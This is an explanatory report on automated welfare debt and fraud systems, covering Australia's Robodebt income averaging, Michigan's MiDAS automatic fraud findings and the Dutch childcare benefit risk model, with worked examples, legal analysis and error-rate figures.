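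The Court granted the government's request for a stay, which suspends the ruling while the case continues in the appeals court and, if necessary, the Supreme Court. The stay allows the expanded SAVE to operate but does not finally decide whether it is lawful. Election experts expected little immediate effect on the November midterms, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Federal law already barred states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before the election, although the majority noted that the law permitted individual inquiries.

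If the majority's reading prevails, it could also weaken the 1988 act's ban on agencies sharing records for a match without a written agreement, at least where the records concern citizenship. The verification duty seems safer because it limits what an agency may do to a person after receiving the information, while the 1996 law, as the majority described it, concerns only requesting, sending and receiving that information.

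## Australia: the employer check removed and annual income averaged

Centrelink had checked matches with employers for years, but no statute expressly required it to. The Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, had a legal power to demand payroll records, and its own guidelines required staff to try every other source before relying on an annual income figure. The department could therefore drop the check in July 2015 without asking Parliament. But the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy, had already advised that raising debts from annual tax figures would be unlawful.

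### The process before and after

Under the old process, a compliance officer began with the claimant's file. A search of the business register might show that the file and the tax record used different names for the same employer, or a call to the claimant might reveal that the employer had given the tax office the wrong dates. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer sought pay records. The guideline allowed the officer to average the annual figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual income, and warned that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who had worked for part of the year.

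The table compares this process with the Online Compliance Intervention, the automated system that Glenn investigated for the Ombudsman.

| Step | Until June 2015 | From September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Staff took the riskiest 20,000 or so each year | The system worked through the remaining cases, back to 2010–11 |
| First contact | An officer read the file and contacted the claimant if necessary | The system sent a letter asking the claimant to confirm the tax figure online |
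| Missing pay records | The officer could demand them from the employer | The claimant had to find them |
| No accepted answer | The officer averaged income as a last resort | The system averaged income after the deadline |
| Calculating the debt | The officer entered each fortnight's earnings | The system calculated it, and officers handled cases it could not process |

The department removed the employer check more than a year before it fully automated the process. From July 2015 it ran an interim version on 100,000 cases. *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of the inquiry's outcomes, lists this as the manual stage of Robodebt. Officers spoke to everyone who responded and calculated the debts themselves, but they no longer asked employers for records. When a claimant gave no answer or an incomplete one, they averaged the annual tax figure, from which neither an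 officer nor a computer could work out fortnightly earnings.

Human Services expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, up from roughly 20,000 a year under the old process. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. It sent debt notices from the online system to 126,571 people in 2016.

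The new cases were probably also weaker evidence of debt. Officers had already reviewed the riskiest files for each past year, and the interim stage had covered the next 100,000. Glenn noted that the final rollout might therefore have included a greater proportion of discrepancies that were not debts. Human Services had stopped checking with employers just as it turned to these cases, which were the most likely to need the check.

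### Savings without staff

The case for the scheme rested on the backlog of uninvestigated matches. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, reproduces many of the planners' emails. In November 2014 a Human Services manager wrote that staff could process only about 30,000 cases that year. The new method would calculate debts automatically from tax data "without verification from employers".

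A draft ministerial brief in January 2015 proposed 866,857 interventions over four years and estimated gross savings and debt of A$1.2 billion, or about A$1,400 per case. At 30,000 cases a year, the old process would have taken almost 29 years to complete that many. Most of the projected savings therefore depended on officers not investigating each case. The Royal Commission found that the designers wanted to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement at the department's end, according to Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*.

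The department's analysts had tested averaging on records from 2010–11. It produced an overpayment in 94 percent of cases and no debt in the other 6 percent. When officers investigated real discrepancies from 2007 to 2010, 17 to 25.5 percent of cases ended without a debt. The two groups of cases were different, so the gap does not measure the error from averaging, but it should still have worried the planners. A second internal analysis found that averaging increased debts by 13 percent. If the A$1.2 billion estimate used averaged income, the projected savings included money that people did not owe.

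### What averaging does to A$26,000

Suppose Ruth, the warehouse worker, lives in Australia, where the tax year runs from July to June. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2011, a total of A$26,000. From January to June 2012 she is out of work and receives Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, which paid a single adult without children about A$488 a fortnight.

The income test for Newstart that year ignored the first A$62 a fortnight. It reduced the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar between A$62 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above A$250. Ruth had no income while she drew the benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. Averaging over the full year instead gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the reduction becomes:

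0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544

This is more than her benefit, so her calculated entitlement is zero. Over thirteen fortnights, the error produces a false debt of about A$6,300, the whole amount she received. A 10 percent recovery fee could add about A$630.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. Centrelink had spread her pay over all twelve months.

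The system averaged income over the period for which the employer said the person had worked, which was not always a full year. If the warehouse had correctly reported that Ruth worked from July to December, the system would have put A$2,000 in each of those thirteen fortnights and nothing in the rest, and she would have had no debt. Errors arose when the dates were wrong or too broad. For example, an employer might report that a student who worked for two weeks in each vacation had worked continuously from the first shift to the last.

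Averaging is also accurate for someone whose pay is the same each fortnight. It can give the right total for uneven pay too, if the person is on benefits throughout and the pay stays within one band of the income test. Suppose a man on Newstart earns A$300 in one fortnight and A$700 in the next. Leaving aside the Working Credit, a concession that let people keep more of their early earnings, his benefit should fall by A$124 and then A$364, a total of A$488. Averaging treats him as earning A$500 in each fortnight and reduces his benefit by A$244 each time, which is also A$488. If he earned nothing and then A$400, however, the correct reduction would be A$184, while averaging would reduce his benefit by only A$138, leaving him A$46 better off. These effects explain why Glenn found that averaging favored some people and overstated the debts of others.

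Steady pay was rare among the people the scheme targeted. In an article on Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who analyzed benefit records for the Royal Commission, reported that about 5 percent of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year. Among young people on youth payments, the figure was below 3 percent. More than 80 percent of the people whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Many were also on benefits for only part of a year. In 2015–16, about 500,000 people started on Newstart and 325,000 left it. Whiteford's figures make it very hard to defend assuming steady pay by default, but they do not show how many debts were wrong, because averaging uneven pay sometimes gives the correct result.

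### Why an annual total could not prove a debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement in a fortnight depended on the income they "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight. An overpayment is the difference between what the agency paid and what the person was entitled to, so the agency needed evidence of income for each fortnight for which it wanted money back. An annual total of A$26,000 cannot show whether Ruth owes anything, because it fits both her real history, in which she owes nothing, and a job that paid A$1,000 every fortnight, in which case she would owe everything.

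The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Act. The government's Solicitor-General had reached a similar view of its legality in September 2019.

Jason Ryman, an official at Human Services, argued in a planning minute of June 2014 that one section of the Act allowed the department to average income, so the only obstacle was a policy of averaging as a last resort. In January 2015 he added that no legislation stated how to calculate a debt. But the Act did state how to calculate the entitlement, and a debt exists only when a payment exceeds the entitlement.

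They could also point out that Australian benefit agencies had averaged income for more than 30 years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this had apparently led to few overestimates and few complaints, because officers had first searched thoroughly for the real figures. Robodebt averaged income without that search. After such a search, an average might be the best estimate left, although the objection that the law requires fortnightly income would still apply.

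### Letters and lost payslips

The scheme moved the burden of proof to claimants, and its letters left out information that would have helped them meet it. Until January 20, 2017, the first letter did not include the phone number of the team that handled these cases. It also did not explain that people could ask for more time or for help from an officer, or that the department might average their income. The earliest letters warned of the 10 percent fee without saying that a reasonable excuse would remove it. Human Services added that explanation to the first letter in August 2016, but reminders and debt notices still omitted it.

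People had 21 days to respond. The system sent its letters to their accounts on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. Many had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and had no reason to expect mail from Centrelink. A woman Glenn calls Ms G had set up her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She learned of a debt of A$2,914 shortly before giving birth, then spent weeks in the hospital with a sick newborn. By the time she could deal with the debt, the department had passed it to a collection agency. After she supplied payslips, an officer reduced it to A$610. Another woman was overseas when her letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. The department made default findings against both women, who had not seen the letters in time.

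The first debts went back to 2010–11, so some people who answered in late 2016 needed payslips that were five or six years old. The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years. When the online system began, the advice on Human Services' website was to keep them for six months, which the department later changed to indefinitely.

People who found most of their payslips could still be given a false debt. When someone accounted for only part of their income, the system averaged the rest over the remaining fortnights. If Ruth found payslips for ten of her thirteen working fortnights and left the rest of the form blank, the system would spread the missing A$6,000 over the other sixteen fortnights, at A$375 each. She was on benefits in thirteen of those fortnights, so she would still have a false debt of A$2,197.

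The case of a woman Glenn calls Ms H shows how much a check with the employer could matter. Tax records suggested that she had worked for one business throughout 2010–11, and the system calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. She told Centrelink that she had left the job in November 2010, and sent bank statements and an employment contract. An officer examined the case and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the business, which had changed owners several times, an officer told her that this was her responsibility.

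A note in her file showed that Centrelink had already contacted the business on December 6, 2010, and confirmed that she had stopped working there on November 26. In January 2017 the department reduced her debt to zero.

Glenn concluded that it was unreasonable and unfair to make people collect evidence that was several years old or that they could not get.

### The data-matching law of 1990

Australian law did protect people after some data matches. The Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990 governs a program in which benefit agencies and the tax office match records using tax file numbers, which identify taxpayers. Before an agency stops or reduces a benefit or recovers an overpayment because of such a match, it must send the person a written notice stating the information and the proposed action. The person has 28 days from receiving the notice to show why the agency should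 not act, and the agency must wait until then.

The Australian act requires notice and delay, like the US act of 1988, but it does not expressly require independent verification, so it would not have forced Centrelink to write to the warehouse. It might still have helped Ruth, because she would presumably have learned from a notice of the proposed action that Centrelink meant to recover about A$6,300 for the first half of 2012. In its first Robodebt letter, Centrelink only asked her to confirm her annual income.

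Human Services told the Ombudsman that its income matching fell outside the 1990 act. It said it used its general information-gathering powers under social security law and followed voluntary guidelines on data matching instead. The file it sent to the tax office contained names, birth dates and addresses but no tax file numbers. Using those numbers would have brought the match under the act and limited the data the department could compare.

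The weak point in this position is that the tax office, after receiving the file, used tax file numbers to extract the records it sent back. Glenn described this step but did not decide whether it brought the match under the act. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government seek legal advice on whether the entire data exchange was lawful.

Linking records without tax file numbers caused few known identity errors. The department estimated that it mismatched about 20 people a year, out of millions of matched records.

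### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Lawyers and policy officials saw the problem before the scheme began. In July 2014 a lawyer at Human Services raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that the department mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman, who was developing the proposal, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

The clearest warning came on November 7 from David Mason, a policy official at the Department of Social Services. He advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that the resulting debts could be legally wrong. He could not see how the government could defend such decisions in a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services had the authority to get the information from employers. On December 18, Social Services lawyers gave brief written advice that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently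 with the legislative framework".

Social Services was slow to pass this on and did not send its conclusions before Christmas. Two of its officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had thought the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but had said nothing like that to Human Services.

By then the proposal was gaining political support. Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on December 23 and asked within days for ways to strengthen the integrity of welfare spending. On January 20, 2015, Social Services finally sent Human Services its written objections, including advice that the calculation did not accord with the law. Ryman drafted a reply the next day and asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One answered that she didn't think there was any. Human Services had recently consulted its own lawyers about the online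 process but had not asked them whether averaging was lawful.

Greggery (2023), one of the barristers who assisted the Royal Commission, explained in *Justice for Robodebt* that the final brief to Morrison, dated February 12, still said the proposal would need a change in the law. Morrison approved further work on February 20. By February 26, Human Services had drafted a budget proposal which stated that no change in the law was necessary. Only the description of the scheme had changed, and no official gave the Royal Commission a clear explanation for the reversal. Greggery pointed to pressures that may have contributed. The government wanted to balance the budget, and it needed votes from outside the governing coalition to pass any new law in the Senate.

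A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25. According to the Royal Commission, the document did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging or that Social Services had advised that it was not legal. A minister reading the document would have had little reason to ask about either.

In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. The government has since adopted the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process, which include attaching any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation.

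### The Ombudsman's report and the department's defense

The Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017, after many complaints. Human Services argued that people could correct the figures by entering their earnings fortnight by fortnight, asking for unlimited reassessments and appealing. One woman had kept her payslips but could not work out how to enter the details, and the department replied that it would have used a fortnightly breakdown if she had given one.

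Glenn accepted part of this defense. He found in his 2017 report that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the person collected the right information and entered it properly. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. This is a large qualification because the department had decided to stop collecting the most useful information.

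He also found that about 20 percent of cases ended without a debt after the department contacted the person, much as under the old process, and he objected to calling this an error rate. He was right that asking someone about a discrepancy is not an error, but the similar percentages do not show that the new process was as accurate. Officers could previously ask the employer about claimants who had not answered, whereas under the new process a person generally had to respond to be cleared. The other 80 percent therefore included people like Ruth whose income nobody had checked.

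The department's 2015 pilot had already suggested that few people would correct the figures. Only 40 percent of recipients got in touch, and half of those accepted the tax data, leaving about one recipient in five who might have offered different figures. Human Services told Glenn that it had not modeled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. He cited five people whose combined debts fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210 after reassessment. They had all complained to the Ombudsman, so they were not typical, but the department had no better evidence about everyone else.

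Glenn was far more critical of the letters, the lack of help and the poor planning. Human Services had already begun sending first letters by registered mail, allowing 28 days from receipt and making it easier to use bank statements. Glenn made eight further recommendations, including a clear explanation of averaging. He also asked the department to use its powers to get records from employers or banks, but only for people who had sought its help and could not reasonably get the records themselves. People who never replied would still face a debt based on an average.

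The report did not say that averaging was unlawful, but the Ombudsman's investigators had not had a fair chance to judge. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely explained that it concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had received the advice against averaging in January 2015 and had written that she was concerned. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, which it also classed as serious corrupt conduct. According to Greggery, a lawyer at Human Services concluded in January 2017 that the law did not permit calculating debts by averaging, and this advice reached the department's senior lawyer.

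Human Services accepted all eight recommendations. In a follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found significant progress in carrying them out. The department was still raising debts from averaged income at the time and did not stop until November 2019.

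## Michigan: fraud findings made without a person or an answer

A claimant who did not respond to Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the debt, whereas a claimant in Australia who did not answer Centrelink's letters could end up with a debt and a 10 percent fee. The Michigan agency began making these fraud findings with MiDAS in October 2013, almost two years before Robodebt started.

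Carr recounts that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state auditor thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, to advise it on finding fraud and to manage the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, built the system.

### From a discrepancy to a garnished wage

Khadija Cole drew unemployment benefits from March 1 to June 28, 2014. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described her case and those of four other claimants who sued over MiDAS.

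The agency detected a discrepancy in Cole's earnings for the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28. On February 12, 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account on MiWAM, the agency's website for claimants, and emailed her to check the account. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.

Cole did not answer. On February 26 MiDAS recorded that she had committed fraud. An employee had opened the case, but the system then moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. By its calculation she had earned exactly $733.45 in every one of the 13 weeks, so the agency had overpaid her by $362 each time, or $4,706 in all. The penalty was $18,824, exactly four times as much. (State law set the penalty at two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether it reached $500.)

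Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. After that, MiDAS automatically sent a letter demanding the overpayment, the penalty and interest. If the person did not pay, MiDAS had their state and federal tax refunds redirected to the agency. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages. Another of the five claimants, Kristen Mendyk, received a statement for $9,355 in benefits, $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest. The agency took $5,983.71 from her refunds and pay between May 2014 and July 2016.

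Cole testified that she first heard of the accusation in the summer of 2016, when a statement of the debt came by mail. Her account records show that somebody logged in often during the period. In 2017 she admitted fraud in a settlement that cut the debt by about two-thirds, which gave her a reason to sign whether or not she had meant to deceive anyone. She may have worked in some or all of those weeks, and the identical weekly figures suggest that the agency did not know which.

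### A questionnaire without an accusation

Cole could not have learned from the questionnaire what the agency suspected. The second opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021) reproduces the usual wording, which began, "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." The agency warned that it would decide on the "available information" if the claimant did not reply, and it listed the penalties for intentional false statements. It did not describe that information or say that failing to reply would itself produce a finding of fraud.

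Claimants who replied could also be found to have committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc*, Judge Lawson (2018) cited an example from the claimants' complaint, a yes-or-no question that began "Did you intentionally provide false information to obtain benefits". Some of the multiple-choice answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant also indicated that she did not mean to give false information.

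The agency's earlier form was better. In September 2012 it sent Hyon Pak, another of the five, a questionnaire that showed what his employer had reported and included a warning that the agency might find fraud. He could reply in his own words. CSG had recommended making the form even clearer by printing the possible overpayment and penalties on it, but the agency did not do so.

The agency did adopt CSG's suggestion to "prorate earnings", another name for income averaging, when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and to offer claimants fewer answers that would clear them, such as saying the overpayment was a mistake.

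CSG proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision and that an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier. But the state's request for proposals, which CSG helped write, called for a system that could decide every type of issue without staff.

### Why silence does not show intent

MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether someone had misled the agency on purpose. Whether a claimant answers a form months or years later is weak evidence of what she knew when she made her claim.

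Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent people. Suppose MiDAS sends the questionnaire to 1,000 people, of whom 100 committed fraud, and 60 percent of each group fail to reply. It then records fraud against 60 guilty people and 540 innocent ones. Ninety percent of the people it penalizes are innocent, the same share as among everyone who was sent the questionnaire, so failing to reply is not evidence of fraud in this example.

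The agency sometimes accused people of fraud when they had no apparent motive. Gregory Saltzman failed to register for work when he opened a new claim in October 2013. The agency mistakenly paid him until February 2014, then accused him of fraud. The judge who threw out the finding pointed out that failing to register doesn't improve anyone's chances of getting benefits, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation.

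### Accounts and addresses people had left

State law at the time gave the agency six years to find fraud, and MiDAS went through claims as old as 2007. Many of the people it questioned had stopped drawing benefits long before and had little reason to check their accounts.

Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted her questionnaire in May 2014 and found fraud a year later, charging her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She had chosen to receive notices electronically, but she said the email gave no sign that the message was important. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits. Someone had opened the account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. She conceded she had probably seen the documents but did not know whether she had read them. A clearer form might have drawn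 an answer during one of those visits.

Letters also failed to reach people. The agency wrote to Mendyk at an address she had left, and several letters came back as undeliverable while it was still collecting from her. A notice sent to Michelle Davison came back in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address by phone on December 29, but it did not resend the questionnaire, and on January 15 it found that she had committed fraud. She later won a late appeal.

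A person who did receive the decision got two notices with the same title and form number. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid. In the other, it accused the person of intentionally misleading it but gave no reasons. Neither notice mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Someone who called the collections office with a question about the finding had to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

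Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal service for unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that MiDAS could send a claimant five or six notices about one claim, and then a separate finding of fraud for each.

### Quarterly wages and missing records

The agency paid benefits by the week, but MiDAS averaged claimants' quarterly wages across the weeks of the quarter, even when a claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.

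Suppose Ruth, the warehouse worker, lives in Michigan and earns $1,000 a week for the first nine weeks of a quarter. She then loses her job and draws $362 a week in benefits for the remaining four. Her employer reports $9,000 for the quarter, which MiDAS spreads evenly over all 13 weeks, at $692.31 a week. If earnings of that size cancel her benefit, she appears to have been overpaid $1,448. A fourfold penalty adds $5,792, for a total of $7,240, although she reported everything correctly.

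Averaging over a quarter is less harmful than averaging over a year, as Australia did. If Ruth's job had ended on the last day of the quarter, MiDAS would have put her wages in the right weeks. But people who claim unemployment benefits often lose their jobs partway through a quarter, so the method was likely to fail for many of them.

The agency had also lost track of evidence it already held. The Free Press found signs that some data had not transferred properly or had been permanently lost when the agency moved its records from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Robert Kester told the agency that he had quit his job in August 2013, and it denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then accused him of fraud over the same claim, and the agency conceded at his hearing that he had not committed fraud.

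Newer documents also went missing. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a separate scanning system that MiDAS could not read. In May 2014 CSG reported that the source documents for earnings cases transferred from the old system were often no longer available. State officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the transfer.

These faults made one another worse. The further back MiDAS searched, the more likely it was that the person had moved and the papers that could clear her were missing. The agency then treated her failure to reply as proof of fraud.

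### The 93 percent figure and the second review

Michigan Public's *State review* reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud while it was deciding cases automatically. According to Michigan Building Trades, the 93 percent figure comes from the first review, in which the agency and the US Department of Labor reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings that the system had made on its own.

People have often cited the wrong source for this figure. The claimants in the *Cahoo* lawsuit attributed it to the state auditor, and a federal appeals court repeated the attribution. Their lawyer later acknowledged taking it from news articles. The auditor did find that judges upheld few of the fraud findings people appealed, but that is a separate statistic about a much smaller group.

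In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency widened its review to include cases in which staff had taken some part. It published interim results in May and final results in August.

| Findings re-examined | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim result | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final result | 40,195 | 85% |
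| Referred to an investigator, final result | 22,589 | 44% |

If the later 40,195 findings included all of the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings in the final review, or 70 percent. The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved by appealing.

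A reversal did not always show that the person had been paid correctly. In the interim results, 72 percent of reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, which the Labor Department had ruled out as evidence. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers were often slow to cooperate. Some of these claimants may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had no proof.

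Another 15 percent of the interim reversals, roughly 1,000 cases, came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new. The agency could have contacted these claimants before accusing them.

### What the comparison says about human review

In the final figures, the error rate was 85 percent for cases without an investigator and 44 percent for cases with one. Investigators may not have caused this difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. It may have referred those with more evidence, or those in which the claimant had replied, and the findings in these cases could have been more accurate even without an investigator.

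The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose investigators received 1,000 cases like the ones MiDAS decided alone, 850 of them wrong. If they upheld all 150 correct accusations and cleared 732 of the false ones, 118 of the remaining 268 findings, or 44 percent, would be wrong. The result would be the same if 44 percent of the cases they received were wrong and they cleared nobody. The published figures therefore don't show whether investigators caught most of the errors or none.

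How much the employees did is also uncertain. In Cole's case, one opened the file. In Davison's, employees' names appear beside nearly every step, yet none sent the questionnaire to her new address. The companies that worked on MiDAS argued in court that people, rather than the computer, had decided most of the five cases. The district court replied that this made little difference, because staff applied the same decision rules as MiDAS, and those rules required a finding of fraud when nobody answered. An employee who had to follow them could not meaningfully review a case.

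The 44 percent still shows how often the agency later withdrew findings that had some staff involvement, nearly 10,000 in all. Many of those staff used the same averaged wages as the computer, so they could not have told which weeks a person had worked, however carefully they checked.

### Federal duties that already existed

Section 1137 of the Social Security Act, the 1984 provision on income checks, probably did not forbid what MiDAS did. It requires an agency to verify the same three facts about income as the 1988 act, including the period in which the person had it, according to the Social Security Administration's *Income and Eligibility Verification System*. MiDAS got that period wrong. But in the U.S. Code (2013) this duty applies to information that a state obtains from the Treasury's tax records, and Michigan's wage figures came from employers.

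The 1988 act had a similar gap, because a state comparing its own wage reports with its own claims was not using a federal database.

Federal grants for running a state's program came with a broader duty. To receive them, a state must use methods reasonably calculated to pay people in full when benefits are due, and must offer a fair hearing to anyone it denies. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) interpreted these conditions to mean that staff had to verify a match independently, whatever its source, and give the person a chance to respond before deciding that the state had overpaid. Under the letter, only staff could find fraud, because doing so required judging credibility and intent.

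The Labor Department described the letter as a reminder of existing law, but it was dated October 1, 2015, after Michigan had switched off its automatic findings. Before the letter, the Michigan agency could point out that no federal rule expressly barred a computer from finding fraud. When a Labor Department official objected in September 2015, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, replied that staff had spent "countless hours" searching the manuals and found no such limit.

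State law required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the district court held that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the rules for finding fraud. He wanted each finding to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence". He also acknowledged that he had never reviewed whether spreading income was legal.

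Federal supervision was also slow. The Labor Department, which had meanwhile been pressing states to reduce improper payments, issued its formal report on Michigan's violations in November 2015, more than two years after MiDAS began. Michigan also had a financial reason not to examine the fraud findings closely. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first review, Michigan Public reported.

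The department later answered states' questions in the *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*. A state that has only a quarterly total of earnings may not spread it over the weeks of the quarter to establish an overpayment. It can spread earnings over a pay period of up to one month, but only after trying again to get weekly figures from both the employer and the claimant. Checking one database against another does not count as verification. Even when the match comes from the state's own wage records, the state must try to contact the employer.

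Under these rules, Michigan would have to ask Ruth's warehouse which weeks she worked. If neither she nor the warehouse replied, the state could stop any current benefits because she had failed to respond, but it could not conclude that it had overpaid her. The department allows a computer to establish an ordinary overpayment, but not fraud, without further staff action if the claimant does not reply and the employer has supplied enough evidence for each week.

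### After August 2015

Moffet-Massey ended the automatic findings in August 2015. She testified that employees had told her MiDAS was treating problems such as late filing or failure to register for work as fraud. The agency kept the system to detect discrepancies and assigned trained staff to investigate them. The legislature later prohibited fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

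Under a court agreement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was to send fraud decisions by mail as well as email, obtain wage records that it could assign to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

The forms changed more slowly. Susan Easton, whose team drafted them, could not recall any changes between 2013 and 2017. In the year to September 2016, when staff were again making the fraud decisions, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency decisions they reviewed, including those that did not involve fraud. People often brought new evidence to those hearings, so not every decision the judges changed was a mistake on the facts the agency had.

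During the pandemic the agency paid out federal benefits, and it later had to decide whether recipients should repay them. It approved 55,000 waivers in May 2022 and more than 7,300 that July, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A waiver frees someone from repaying, but they may already have spent months expecting to have to find the money.

Michigan is now replacing MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) announced that the agency had signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte in April 2023. Bridge Michigan put the cost at $78 million over ten years and reported that the system should be running by 2025. The agency missed that date. SBAM's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency Delays the Rollout of MiUI System* (2025) described a plan to move employers to the new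 system, MiUI, before moving claimants in the summer of 2026.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then set the employers' launch of MiUI for February 23, 2026, and closed its offices and online services for several days beforehand (*UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade*, 2026). Claimants were still waiting for their part of the system at that point. The Labor Department does not certify vendors' products in advance, so Michigan itself must make sure the new system follows the rules on verification and fraud.

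## The Netherlands: officials reviewed the files and the errors stood

The Dutch tax office had people review the childcare benefit claims it found suspicious, whereas Michigan's MiDAS could accuse a claimant of fraud without anyone reading the file. The office still wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). The estimate dates from 2020, before the government had decided most of the compensation claims. Some reviewers did not know why the computer had sent them a file. Others found a genuine mistake of a few hundred euros, which the office's rules turned into a debt of many thousands.

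### Payment before checking

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study and use a registered provider. The state's share ranges from 33.3 percent for high-income families to 96 percent for low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

The tax office pays the benefit in advance, before anyone knows exactly what parents will earn or how much childcare they will use. Afterwards it calculates what each family was entitled to and reclaims any excess. A father who expects to earn €30,000 and gets a raise in September may well have to pay something back, although he has done nothing wrong.

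The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described this system in its 2020 investigation *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The law gave the office eight weeks to start paying, so it usually paid before it could check claims, which made the system easy to abuse. In one case, criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The office had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly for political reasons, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus.

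### A score without reasons

In 2013 the office began using a risk classification model. The office's computer calculated a draft award for each application and turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions once a month. Before each monthly run, the model selected applications that seemed likely to contain mistakes, and an official assessed them by hand. The director of the benefits division told the authority that the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later.

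The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a score from 0 to 1 based on how closely it resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, including the number of children, the distance between the home and the childcare, and whether the applicant was Dutch. According to an employee, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. The office also said that in principle it checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

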